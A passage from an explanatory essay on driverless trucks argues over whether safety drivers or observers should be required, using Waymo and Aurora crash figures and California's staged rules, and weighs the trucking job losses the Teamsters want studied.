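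If a requirement is expensive, the person on board should prevent enough crashes to justify the cost. The companies are right that nobody has shown this for observers, but their argument doesn't extend to safety drivers. Waymo estimates that its safety drivers prevented more than half of potential contacts around Phoenix. Those were cars on city streets, but it would be surprising if safety drivers in trucks with equally immature software prevented nothing.

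The trucks' record is too short to show that they no longer need a person on board. Aurora (2026) reported "hundreds of thousands of driverless miles" without a collision attributable to its system. American police record roughly half a million crashes a year involving large trucks, or about one every 650,000 miles, whoever was at fault. A truck with a human driver could easily go a few hundred thousand miles without causing one, especially on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. An observer also sat behind the wheel for many of Aurora's miles.

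Requiring a trained safety driver is reasonable while a company is still testing a truck on a new type of road. A permanent requirement is much harder to justify, because it would apply even after the software had a long record of driving better than people. California's staged rules fit the evidence better than AB 316 did, although 500,000 miles should be a minimum for moving to the next stage and not a sign that the truck is safe.

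### Jobs

The unions have a stronger argument about employment. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks, and many of them mainly make long freeway trips between depots, which are the easiest trips to automate. The effect so far is small. If each of the 200 trucks Aurora wanted by the end of 2026 did the work of two drivers, the fleet would replace 400 drivers. But a company that can run a truck for 20 hours a day at a lower cost has a strong incentive to expand.

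The Teamsters are right to want an economic study. It could show how many drivers would lose work, where and how quickly, and how many jobs would open in depots, roadside repair and short-distance haulage. Legislators could then decide whether to pay for retraining, tax the savings or slow the change.

Requiring an operator would protect jobs only in part, because the person kept in the cab would have duller and possibly worse-paid work. Employers would also be tempted to meet the requirement with someone like Aurora's observer, who costs less to train than a safety driver and has no duty to watch the road. If legislators want the person to prevent crashes, they have to specify the training, the working hours, and a duty to supervise and take over. If they mainly want to protect truckers' incomes, they could do that directly, without making anyone sit idle through a 17-hour drive.
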